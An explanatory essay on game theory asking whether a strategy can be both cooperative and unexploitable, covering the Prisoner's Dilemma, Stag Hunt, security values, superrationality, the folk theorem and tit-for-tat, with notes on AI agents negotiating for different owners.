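# Whether an agent can be both cooperative and unexploitable

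## What would it mean for one strategy to be both cooperative and unexploitable?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its oldest problems is that two parties can often do better by working together than by each looking after themselves, but whoever cooperates gives the other a chance to take the benefit and return nothing. An agent that guards against this may never get cooperation started. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have all looked for strategies that can establish cooperation without being exploited, and their findings differ a good deal from one kind of encounter to another.

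### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. It goes back to the 1950s, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher asked colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to play several rounds of some two-player games, as Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) recount in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*. Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. Four numbers describe the results. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects on a cooperator; R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate; P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect; and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T is greater than R, R greater than P, and P greater than S. With the common values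 of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this, Alice's payoff first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Most authors also require that 2R exceed T + S. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so two players who cooperate steadily get 3 each per round, more than the 2.5 they would average by taking turns exploiting each other.

The prisoner's dilemma is named for a story about two prisoners being interrogated separately, but the same structure appears in more ordinary situations. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) describes two people who share a network, each with software that can either slow down when traffic is heavy or ignore the congestion. If both slow down, each waits 1 millisecond; if neither does, each waits 3. If only one slows down, that user waits 4 milliseconds and the other doesn't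 wait.

A strategy is a complete rule for playing. In a single round, it can be a fixed move, such as "defect", or a probability, such as "cooperate half the time". In a repeated game, it must specify what to do after every possible sequence of earlier moves. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating; if he defects, she gets 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. Defecting is therefore her best response to anything he does, and the same holds for him. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The single-round game has only one, mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

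### What a player can guarantee

Alice may not know what Bob will do, or may not trust her guess, but she can still work out what she is sure to get. Suppose she cooperates with probability *p*. The worst Bob can do to her is defect, which gives her 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − *p*. She does best in this case by setting *p* to zero, which gives her 1. This is her security value, the highest average payoff she can guarantee whatever Bob does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it always equals P. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call it the safety level in *Maxmin Strategies*, and Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) call it the minimax value in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*.

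In this game the equilibrium strategy is also the guaranteed one, but in general playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect an agent. Tennenholtz, in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, objects to using equilibrium analysis in AI because it gives the individual agent no guarantee. In a standard game called Battle of the Sexes, for example, a couple choose separately between two films. If both go to her favourite, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If both go to his, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they go to different films, both get 0. Going to the same film is a Nash equilibrium, whichever film it is. If each goes to their own favourite, each has played their part of an equilibrium, but both get 0. She could have guaranteed herself an average of 2/3 by choosing her favourite with probability 1/3.

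Guarantees also come in degrees. Roman and colleagues call a strategy epsilon-safe if its user's average payoff is never more than a small amount, epsilon, below the security value. "Epsilon-secure" means the same thing. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates one time in ten is epsilon-secure for an epsilon of 0.1, because its worst average payoff is 0.9, which is 0.1 below the security value.

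### Three things "exploited" can mean

People use the word "exploited" for at least three different bad outcomes, and a strategy can be protected against one but still vulnerable to another.

A player's security loss is the amount by which their payoff falls below their security value. If Alice cooperates once and Bob defects, she gets 0 when she could have guaranteed herself 1, so her loss is 1. The loss depends only on her own payoffs, not on Bob's motives. The couple at separate films both suffered a security loss, although neither was trying to take advantage of the other.

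Being outscored means ending up with less than the other player. Suppose Alice cooperates in all ten rounds while Bob defects in one and cooperates in the rest. She collects 27 points and he collects 32. She has been outscored, but she has earned nearly three times the 10 points she could have guaranteed. If both had defected in every round, neither would have been outscored and each would have finished with 10. Anyone who judges play only by whether a player is outscored has to prefer the second result.

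The comparison also depends on how the payoffs are measured. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain that a utility scale represents one agent's preferences, and multiplying all of that agent's payoffs by ten does not change those preferences. If Bob's payoffs are multiplied by ten, mutual cooperation gives Alice 3 and Bob 30, but it would be odd to say that he has beaten her. Saying that one player outscored another therefore requires a common unit, such as money or reproductive success. Security loss does not require one, because it compares Alice's result only with her own alternatives.

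In the last sense, Alice is exploited if she stays above her security value but receives a smaller part of the joint gain than a fair division would give her. Some strategies for the repeated game are designed to bring this about. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak describe a family of "extortioners", one of which can hold its user's gain above P at twice the other player's gain, whatever the other player does. If Bob plays this strategy, Alice earns most by cooperating in every round. When she does, he defects in a quarter of the rounds on average, which gives her 2.25 a round and him 3.5. Her gain over mutual defection is 1.25 and his is 2.5. She has suffered no security loss, since 2.25 is more than double what she could guarantee herself. Yet she gets only a third of the joint gain in a symmetric game, where it is hard to justify anything other than an equal split.

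Alice is also outscored in that example. But when the players start from different positions, one complaint can arise without the other. Suppose two firms can earn 10 together, and that without a deal the first would earn 4 and the second nothing. Cooperation adds 6. If they split the 10 equally, neither outscores the other, but the first firm gains only 1 of the 6. Whether that is unfair depends on the standard of fairness, and people who agree that the division should be fair may still disagree about the standard.

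### Partners and rivals

According to *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course on cooperation among AI systems, researchers are still working on a formal definition of "cooperative." A workable definition for the Prisoner's Dilemma is that a cooperative strategy reaches mutual cooperation with copies of itself and with others willing to reciprocate. This leaves open how the strategy treats everyone else, so always cooperating satisfies the definition, and so do many strategies that retaliate.

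*Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) precisely defines two kinds of strategy for repeated play. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and if its user averages less than R, the other player also averages less than R, whatever that player does. Suppose R is 3, Alice uses a partner strategy, and Bob averages at least 3. By definition, Alice must then average at least 3 as well. But no round gives them more than 6 in total, so both average exactly 3. Bob can therefore never average more than he would from mutual cooperation, and using the same strategy as Alice is a best response to hers.

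A rival strategy (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund say "competitive") ensures that its user never ends up with less than the other player. Always defecting is the simplest example. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, being a rival is a stronger protection than security. Two players together earn at least 2 per round, the total from mutual defection, so a player who always gets at least half of the total averages at least 1.

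Partners have no such floor. Suppose a strategy cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and cooperates one time in five after a defection. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund proved that testing a strategy with a memory of one round against two opponents is enough to check that it is a partner. One opponent always defects, and in a long game it averages 1.8 against this strategy. The other defects after each round of mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise, and it averages about 2.86. Both figures are below 3, so the strategy is a partner. But its user averages only 0.8 a round against the constant defector, a security loss of 0.2. The partner condition removes the other player's reason to defect, but it does not make up the user's loss when the other player defects anyway.

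### Why the two demands seem to clash

An agent that always cooperates earns 3 a round with its copy and 0 against a defector. An agent that always defects can never be pushed below 1, and it can never rise above 1 with its copy either. Choosing at random between the two moves does not help. If an agent cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, its average against a copy is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², and its guaranteed average is 1 − *p*:

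| Probability of cooperating | Average against a copy | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |

Every step towards cooperation makes an agent somewhat less secure. According to Roman and colleagues, perfect safety would require always defecting, while perfect performance with agents that reward cooperation would require always cooperating.

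The partner and rival definitions conflict on the first move. A partner has to open by cooperating, or two partners would not earn the full 3 together. A rival has to open by defecting, or a constant defector would take 5 in the first round and stay ahead. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak conclude that no strategy can be both when the expected number of rounds is finite. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) use the term "friendly rival" for a strategy that is both, which requires special conditions.

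### Conditioning information

All the strategies in the table above treat everyone alike. The obvious alternative is to cooperate with those who cooperate and defect against the rest, and Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund note that experiments suggest many people would like to play this way. But in a single simultaneous round, Alice has to choose before she knows what Bob has done, so unless something binds him, she must either trust him or defect.

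To be both cooperative and unexploitable, an agent needs information about the other player. A conditional strategy makes the agent's choice depend on what it has learned about the other player, and conditioning information is whatever the agent can observe before it acts. This information might be the other player's past moves, as in tit-for-tat, which simply copies the last one. It might also be a record of how the other player has treated third parties, a signal, or, if the players are computer programs, the other program's source code.

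How much this helps depends on how accurate the information is. Suppose each agent receives a signal about whether it faces a copy of itself or a constant defector, and each signal is independently right with probability *q*. The agent cooperates when the signal indicates a copy. Its average payoff against a copy is then 1 + 3*q* − *q*², as before. Its average payoff against the defector is now *q*, which rises with accuracy, whereas the earlier guarantee fell as *q* rose.

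- If the signal is no better than a coin toss, the agent gets 2.25 from its copy and 0.5 from the defector, exactly the result of cooperating at random half the time.
- At 90 per cent accuracy it gets 2.89 and 0.9.
- With a perfect signal it gets 3 and 1, and the conflict between cooperation and security has gone.

The three cases have the same payoffs and differ only in the information available. The calculation assumes that the defector cannot tamper with the signal. If Bob can make himself look like a copy whenever he likes, Alice cooperates, he defects, and her average against him returns to 0, however accurate the signal is for everybody else. A conditional strategy can fail because the signal is mistaken or because someone forges it, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

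This suggests a test for each kind of encounter. Suppose the agent knew everything relevant about the other player, reliably and in time to act on it. If it could then cooperate without being exploited, the conflict between cooperating and being unexploitable came from poor information, and better records or signals might remove it. If it still could not, the conflict is built into the game. This may well be true of the couple choosing a film, who can know each other's preferences perfectly and still want different outings, and who get nothing if both insist on their favourite. The result may also depend on the kind of exploitation, since the player who averaged 2.25 against an extortioner was quite secure but still had grounds to complain of exploitation.

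### Agents with different owners

The question matters in practice because companies have begun to deploy AI agents that deal with other agents on behalf of different people. Cecilia Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, expects these interactions to shift from mostly cooperative to mixed-motive, where the parties' interests partly conflict. Humans have social norms, laws and institutions to keep such interactions tolerable, but she points out that AI agents mostly lack equivalents. She wants researchers to study exploitability, among other properties, meaning how easily other agents can take advantage of an agent and whether it protects itself.

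An agent that cooperates even when this harms its owner may also never reach the market. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks students to imagine choosing between an assistant that always puts the common good first and one that puts its owner first, and guesses that most people and companies would choose the second. The guess isn't based on a survey, but it seems safe. If it is right, designers who want cooperative agents to be widely used have to make them hard to exploit. Excessive caution can hurt owners too, because two agents that only protect themselves leave each owner with 1 when each could have had 3.

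Software agents may be able to solve this problem in ways that people cannot. Conitzer and Oesterheld (*Foundations of Cooperative AI*, 2023) argue that AI agents differ in some respects from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied, and that this creates both opportunities and difficulties. One program can, at least in principle, read another program's code, whereas Alice cannot read Bob's intentions.

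## Why can no strategy be both in a single anonymous encounter?

Suppose Alice and Bob meet once, choose at the same time, and never meet again. Alice knows nothing about Bob, so her choice can't depend on him, and her strategy is a single number, the probability *p* that she cooperates.

### The proof

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, her average against a defector is 1 − *p*. For any payoffs it is *p*S + (1 − *p*)P, so her security loss is

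P − [*p*S + (1 − *p*)P] = *p*(P − S).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, P is greater than S, so the loss is zero only if *p* is zero. A strategy that never suffers a security loss must therefore always defect, even against its own copy, so it is not cooperative. The same conclusion follows if Alice's worry is being outscored, because against a defector she finishes *p*(T − S) behind on average, which is also zero only if *p* is zero.

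The proof needs only one possible opponent who would exploit Alice, however rare such opponents are. She may reasonably think that most people are decent and decide to cooperate, but then she is taking a risk she expects to benefit from, and she no longer has a guarantee against being exploited.

If Alice will tolerate a loss of up to epsilon, she can cooperate with a probability of up to epsilon/(P − S). With the usual payoffs, P − S is 1, so each additional ten percentage points of cooperation raises her possible loss by 0.1. Because the relationship is linear, she can't cooperate a lot while risking only a small loss. Roman and colleagues describe the trade-off in the first round of play as "fairly stark".

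The slope of the line is P − S, so it doesn't depend on T or R. If somebody compensated victims so that S rose from 0 to 0.9, Alice could cooperate every time and never lose more than 0.1, even though Bob would be no more trustworthy than before.

### The Stag Hunt

The conflict between being cooperative and being unexploitable appears in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, which means that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). Neither move dominates in the Stag Hunt, so the conflict doesn't depend on dominance.

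In the usual stag hunt story, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Roman and colleagues use a version in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector 3/4. When Bob cooperates, Alice now does best to cooperate too, since 1 is more than 3/4. Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, and so is mutual defection. Alice should cooperate if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to cooperate.

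Her security value is still P, here 1/4, and she can guarantee it only by defecting. If she cooperates with probability *p* and Bob defects, she falls short of P by *p*(P − S), here *p*/4. The formula hasn't changed because the proof uses only the fact that S is lower than P, not that defecting dominates.

Roman and colleagues, for example, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward, and then had them play matches of 100 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learning agent and its copy ended up defecting and scored about 25 each. In the Stag Hunt, the same kind of agent scored 99.53 out of a possible 100 with its copy. Against an adversary that defected, it scored 0.13, when it could have guaranteed itself 25. The agent's network could remember earlier rounds, but the agent seems to have kept cooperating anyway.

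The two games differ in how much players gain from a little cooperation. The table below shows the loss as a share of the most Alice could lose by cooperating, and the gain as a share of the most she and her copy could gain over mutual defection.

| Probability of cooperating | Share of the loss | Share of the gain, Prisoner's Dilemma | Share of the gain, Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 14.5% | 4% |
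| 0.5 | 50% | 62.5% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 94.5% | 84% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first small increase in the probability of cooperating brings the largest gain for the exploitability it adds, because a player who occasionally cooperates usually meets a defecting copy, which then gets the high payoff of 5. In the Stag Hunt, partial cooperation brings little gain for the exploitability it adds, because a player who hunts stag only half the time often does so alone and catches nothing.

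Larger groups make the problem worse. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a game invented by his friend Wolf, a mathematician. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter would hold back without hesitation, and he was amazed that Wolf would push even if the other nineteen were logicians.

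There is a case for pushing in Wolf's Dilemma. Holding back is worth more than a guaranteed $100 only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above one in ten. If each of them independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, then holding back is worth about $377 on average. At 88 per cent it is worth about $88, and pushing is better. Hofstadter worries about what he calls "reverberant doubt". A player who feels a slight doubt realises that the others probably feel it too, and this makes the doubt much more serious.

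In Chicken, the order of the two lowest payoffs is reversed. If T is 5, R is 3, S is 1 and P is 0, Alice guarantees herself 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so cooperating is the secure move. Against a defector she gets 1 and he gets 5, so he outscores her even though she has no security loss.

### Should similar reasoners cooperate anyway?

Hofstadter was unhappy with the standard analysis of the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 1983 he tried the game on twenty friends. Each sent him one choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which counted against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0. He asked them not to consult anyone and to care only about their own winnings. They would get $57 each if all cooperated and $19 each if all defected.

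Hofstadter thought the players should all cooperate, and he compared the choice to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. In the same way, if the dilemma has a rational answer, all rational players will reach it, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each player prefers $57 to $19, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter held that this applies even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. He called people who reason this way, and who rely on each other to do so, "superrational". As Demski notes in an Alignment Forum article on the term, Hofstadter never published a full theory of it, but his examples make clear that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy as well as their own.

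Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so defectors got $43 and cooperators $15. The cooperators did not necessarily share Hofstadter's reason. One flipped a coin. Another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, which suggests the game was not really anonymous for him. One defector, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, supposed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then worked out that with that many cooperators he would earn far more by defecting. Hofstadter complains that Buresh used his similarity to the others to predict their choices and then ignored it when making his own.

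The economist Ken Binmore considers the superrational argument an old fallacy. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he connects it with his mother's habit of asking "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" and with Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could wish everyone to follow. In a review of work by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, he calls it the "Symmetry Fallacy" and credits it to the psychologist Anatole Rapoport.

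Game theorists usually accept Hofstadter's first step, that two rational players in a symmetric game may well reach the same conclusion. But it doesn't follow that Alice can pick which conclusion they reach. If reason recommends defecting and Alice cooperates, she has departed from the reasoning she shares with Bob, and the fact that rational players think alike is no longer grounds for expecting him to cooperate too. Hofstadter saw part of this difficulty. He admitted that the word "choose" was misleading, and that the circular reasoning supports itself whether the players settle on C or D. He broke the tie by comparing $57 with $19, which makes sense only if a player may treat the shared answer as open until her own reasoning settles it.

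Philosophers still disagree about whether Alice should defect. Some say she should because they judge an act by what it causes, and she can't affect what Bob does. Others judge an act by what it is evidence of, and may tell her to cooperate if her choice is good evidence about his.

Both sides need to know how closely the two choices are connected, and Hofstadter himself says that players who regard their decisions as independent should defect. Suppose Bob does whatever Alice does with probability *r* and otherwise defects. If Alice judges acts by what they indicate, cooperating is worth 3*r* and defecting is worth 1, so she should cooperate when *r* is above one third. If Bob would instead cooperate whenever he isn't matching her, the threshold rises to one half, because she gains more by defecting against a cooperator.

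Alice learns nothing about *r* from an anonymous encounter. Hofstadter chose friends as his players and told them they were all about equally bright, and even they did not all answer alike. Programs that can read each other's source code are in a better position because each can check whether the other reasons as it does.

Even a high value of *r* does not give Alice security. If *r* is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 on average, but if Bob is a defector whose choice is unconnected to hers, she gets 0, like any other cooperator. Hofstadter also considered players who choose at random. He found that two players who cooperate with the same probability do best when that probability is 1, which is also where the guaranteed average is lowest.

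People often cooperate in one-shot games, although some language models defect. Binmore (2006) reports in *Why do people cooperate?* that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. He thinks the game reminds them of everyday dealings in which they meet the same people again and can punish cheats. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger had the Orma, an East African people, play a game about contributing to a common fund, her research assistants at once recognised it as "harambee", their word for village collections to build things such as schools. Villagers enforce contributions to those collections, but nobody enforced contributions in her game.

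If Binmore is right, people who keep playing against a new opponent each time should gradually stop cooperating. He cites two surveys of common-fund experiments in which 90 per cent of subjects ended up contributing nothing. Other economists think subjects are generous early on because they care about each other's payoffs. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, but doubts that this explains much of the cooperation. The decline fits his view but doesn't rule out the other, since a generous person may also stop giving after seeing that others don't.

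### Would evolution favour cooperators?

Perhaps people don't need an argument for cooperating if evolution has made them want to. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models this possibility. Members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a game. Each acts on their own preferences, which may differ from the game's payoffs. For example, a person might enjoy cooperating even when it lowers their payoff. The payoffs determine which preferences spread, and an outcome is stable if a small group of newcomers with different preferences cannot overturn it.

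Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs, and that every strict equilibrium, one in which each player would do worse by switching to anything else, is stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and it is strict, so it is the only stable outcome. If everyone cooperated because they enjoyed it, a newcomer who defected would collect 5 in almost every meeting while the others got 3, and defectors would spread. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict equilibria, so both are stable, and a population can remain stuck in the worse one.

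When everyone can observe everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give two players more if both used it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation.

Mutual defection now fails because newcomers can invade by defecting against the existing population while recognising and cooperating with each other. They get 1 from the defectors, just as the defectors do, and 3 from each other, so on average they do better and multiply. Mutual cooperation can last if people cooperate only when they are certain that the other player will. A defector who arrives among them gets 1 in almost every meeting, while they get 3 from one another. These people are cooperative and secure in a single encounter, but only because they can tell whether the other player will cooperate.

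Observation does not guarantee an efficient result in every model of this kind. An early version of Herold and Kuzmics's 2009 paper on observable preferences had the subtitle "Almost anything is stable", so the efficiency result probably depends on which preferences a model allows.

The model also assumes that preferences are visible. Economists and philosophers have suggested that people's expressions reveal their preferences, an idea that game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. Binmore notes that Darwin considered and rejected it. Anyone who could pass for a cooperator would earn 5 from each person they fooled, so people have a strong incentive to learn how. As evidence that they do learn, Binmore points out that newspapers are full of successful deceit. But newspapers rarely report when somebody judges a stranger correctly, which weakens this evidence.

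## How far does repeated play remove the conflict?

If Alice and Bob expect to meet again, Alice can base her next move on Bob's last one, which she couldn't do in a single encounter. Bob has to take that into account when he decides whether to cheat her. In the first round, though, both players have to choose before either has seen the other move.

### Retaliation as an incentive

Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. The match then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten rounds when δ is 0.9. Economists usually read δ as patience, because people value a payoff now more than the same payoff later. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, find the probability reading more natural for software, since a machine can always break down. The arithmetic is the same either way. The discounted average puts a match on the same scale as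 a single round. To calculate it, each payoff is multiplied by the chance that its round takes place, and the sum of the results is multiplied by 1 − δ. A player who gets 3 in every round has a discounted average of 3.

A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, applies this strategy to two construction firms that bid for city contracts and can either keep prices high or undercut each other. Each firm gets 3 per round if both keep prices high and 1 if both undercut. If only one undercuts, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both firms use grim trigger, each averages 3. A firm that undercuts from the start against grim trigger gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of 5 − 4δ, where δ is the discount factor. This is no better than 3 when δ is at least 1/2. In general, the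 threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection.

Tit-for-tat needs more patience from the other player than grim trigger does, because it resumes cooperation after a defector cooperates again. It depends only on the last move, so Bob's best plan against it must be one of three: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Always defecting gives him 5 − 4δ, as before. Alternating gives him 5, then 0, then 5 again, a discounted average of 5/(1 + δ). This is no better than the 3 he gets from always cooperating if δ is at least 2/3. In general, alternating doesn't benefit him if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). Grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the expected match length is two rounds, while tit-for-tat needs three.

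### The folk theorem

These are examples of a more general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem because it was widely known among them before anybody published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the classical version and proves a stronger one. In the classical version, if the players are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that they could reach by some pattern of moves and that gives each of them more than their security value. In that equilibrium, they get exactly those payoffs.

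In the proof, the players follow the pattern until one of them departs from it, and the other then holds the offender down to the security value forever. Departing earns at most one large payoff, followed by the security value in every later round. Staying with the pattern earns more than the security value on average, and when δ is close enough to 1, this difference adds up to more than any single gain.

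The weak point is the threat, since carrying it out may hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the player being punished gets 0 a round and the punisher gets −2, so the punisher would rather let the matter drop. Their stronger theorem deals with this for all two-player games. After a departure both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to the pattern, and any departure during the punishment starts it again. With our payoffs the punishment is mutual defection. A defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each punishment round, so the punishment deters him if δ + δ² + … over its length comes to at least 1. One round is never enough. Two rounds are enough when δ is at least 0.618, and three when it is at least 0.544. (With three or more players the theorem needs an extra condition. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which all three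 players always receive the same payoff, so that nobody can reward the punishers for their trouble.)

Tit-for-tat fails this stricter test. Suppose Bob defects once and δ is above 2/3. If Alice retaliates as the strategy requires, they take turns exploiting each other and she averages 5/(1 + δ), which is less than the 3 she would get by overlooking the defection. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but each is deterred from defecting by a threat that the other would regret carrying out.

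The theorem doesn't protect Alice if Bob is spiteful, mistaken, or playing his part in a different equilibrium, and there are many others. In one, both always defect. In another, Alice always cooperates while Bob defects in three rounds out of five, and either of them responds to a break in the pattern by defecting forever. She averages 1.2 and he averages 4.2, and if both are patient enough, neither gains by changing. Suppose Alice expects steady cooperation and Bob expects this arrangement. Like the couple who went to different films, they have failed to coordinate, so she retaliates when he defects and both end up averaging close to 1.

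### How well tit-for-tat protects its user

A strategy's protection against exploitation depends on how it does against the worst opponent, and tit-for-tat does rather well by this measure. Suppose Alice plays tit-for-tat and Bob defects while she cooperates. She then defects until he cooperates, and in the round when he does, she scores 5 and he scores 0. She cooperates again in the next round. Bob must therefore be exploited once before he can exploit her again, so he can exploit her at most one more time than she exploits him. They score the same in all other rounds, so Bob can never finish more than T − S = 5 points ahead, however long the match lasts.

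*When Is Tit-for-Tat Unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) identifies the symmetric two-player games in which even a very sophisticated opponent can beat tit-for-tat by only a limited amount. These are the exact potential games, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing their own move, and they include every symmetric game with two moves per player. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (2012), by the same economists, proves a similar bound for the rule "imitate-if-better". In exact potential games, no opponent can beat that rule by more than the largest payoff difference in a single round.

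The security loss is small too. Relative to the 1 point a round that Alice could guarantee herself, she gains 2 when both players cooperate, gains 4 when she exploits Bob, and loses 1 when he exploits her. At most one of the rounds in which he exploits her goes unanswered, so her total never falls more than 1 point short. The worst opponent is one who always defects. Against him she gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so her discounted average is δ and her loss is 1 − δ, or (1 − δ)(P − S) in general. The loss is 0.1 when δ is 0.9 and 0.01 when δ is 0.99, and it reaches zero only in the limit as δ approaches 1. In a single encounter, a player willing to lose at most 0.1 could cooperate with probability at most 0.1. In repeated play with δ at 0.9, Alice has the same worst-case loss but cooperates in every round with a copy of herself.

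The bound on tit-for-tat's security loss depends on the payoffs. It holds because taking turns at exploitation gives each player an average of 2.5 a round, well above P. If T is 5, R is 4.5, P is 4 and S is 0, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating holds tit-for-tat to 2.5 a round, when defecting would have guaranteed 4. The opponent also gets 2.5, so he hasn't outscored tit-for-tat, but its security loss per round no longer shrinks as the match gets longer. Grim trigger avoids this because it never takes the sucker's payoff more than once in any Prisoner's Dilemma, but one accidental defection ends cooperation for good.

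### When both players know the last round

So far nobody has known which round would be the last. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob both know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. What they do in round 99 then can't change round 100, so both defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tit-for-tat still protects Alice, who loses at most 1 point in total, but Bob no longer has a reason to cooperate with her.

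People nonetheless cooperate in such games, usually until near the end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) offer an explanation in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Both players are rational, but Bob thinks there is a small chance *q* that Alice can only play tit-for-tat. If she ever departs from it, Bob learns that she can play otherwise, and both defect from then on. With many rounds left, she would lose a lot from this, so she imitates tit-for-tat. Bob may be nearly certain that she is pretending, but he still does well to cooperate.

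Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on *q*, not on the length of the match. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their result implies that Alice certainly plays tit-for-tat while more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain. That is 62 rounds if *q* is one in ten and 602 if it is one in a hundred, though they note that their bounds are loose. The argument still works if Bob knows that Alice is rational but she isn't sure that he knows.

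Whether players cooperate depends a good deal on what they suspect about each other. In a variant where each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, Kreps and colleagues find that cooperation can happen but need not. Fudenberg and Maskin show that almost any payoffs above the security values can be equilibrium payoffs of a long finite game if players allow for a suitable kind of irrational type, however small its probability. On that view, the 1982 result shows that cooperation is consistent with rationality, but gives much less reason to think that rational players should expect it.

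Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in the laboratory and report in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it appears to predict well. A very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*.

### The price of moving first

Tit-for-tat loses something only because it cooperates before it knows anything about the other player. Could a strategy avoid even that loss and still cooperate later?

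To keep the sums simple, ignore discounting and count total points. Alice wants a guarantee that her expected total will never fall below 1 per round, whatever Bob does. At some point in the match, let *K* be the amount by which her expected total so far exceeds 1 per round. If she now cooperates with probability *a*, Bob may defect in this round and in every round after it. She loses *a*(P − S) and can never win it back, because nobody averages more than P against a constant defector. Her guarantee therefore requires

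*a*(P − S) ≤ *K*.

An exactly secure player can cooperate only out of a surplus that the other player has already given her. At the start *K* is zero, so she defects. If Bob also uses an exactly secure strategy, he defects too, so neither gains a surplus and they never start cooperating, however long they play.

An exactly secure player can cooperate with somebody who is willing to go first. Suppose Bob plays tit-for-tat, and Alice defects until she has a surplus over the 1 point per round that defection guarantees her, then cooperates for as long as the surplus lasts. In round one she gets 5 and he gets 0, which gives her a surplus of 4. In round two she cooperates while he retaliates, so she gets 0 and he gets 5. From round three on both cooperate, and each has given up 1 point compared with cooperating from the start. Alice never risked falling below her guaranteed total, and Bob took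 a small risk that turned out well. If both players used Alice's strategy, neither would cooperate first and they would defect in every round.

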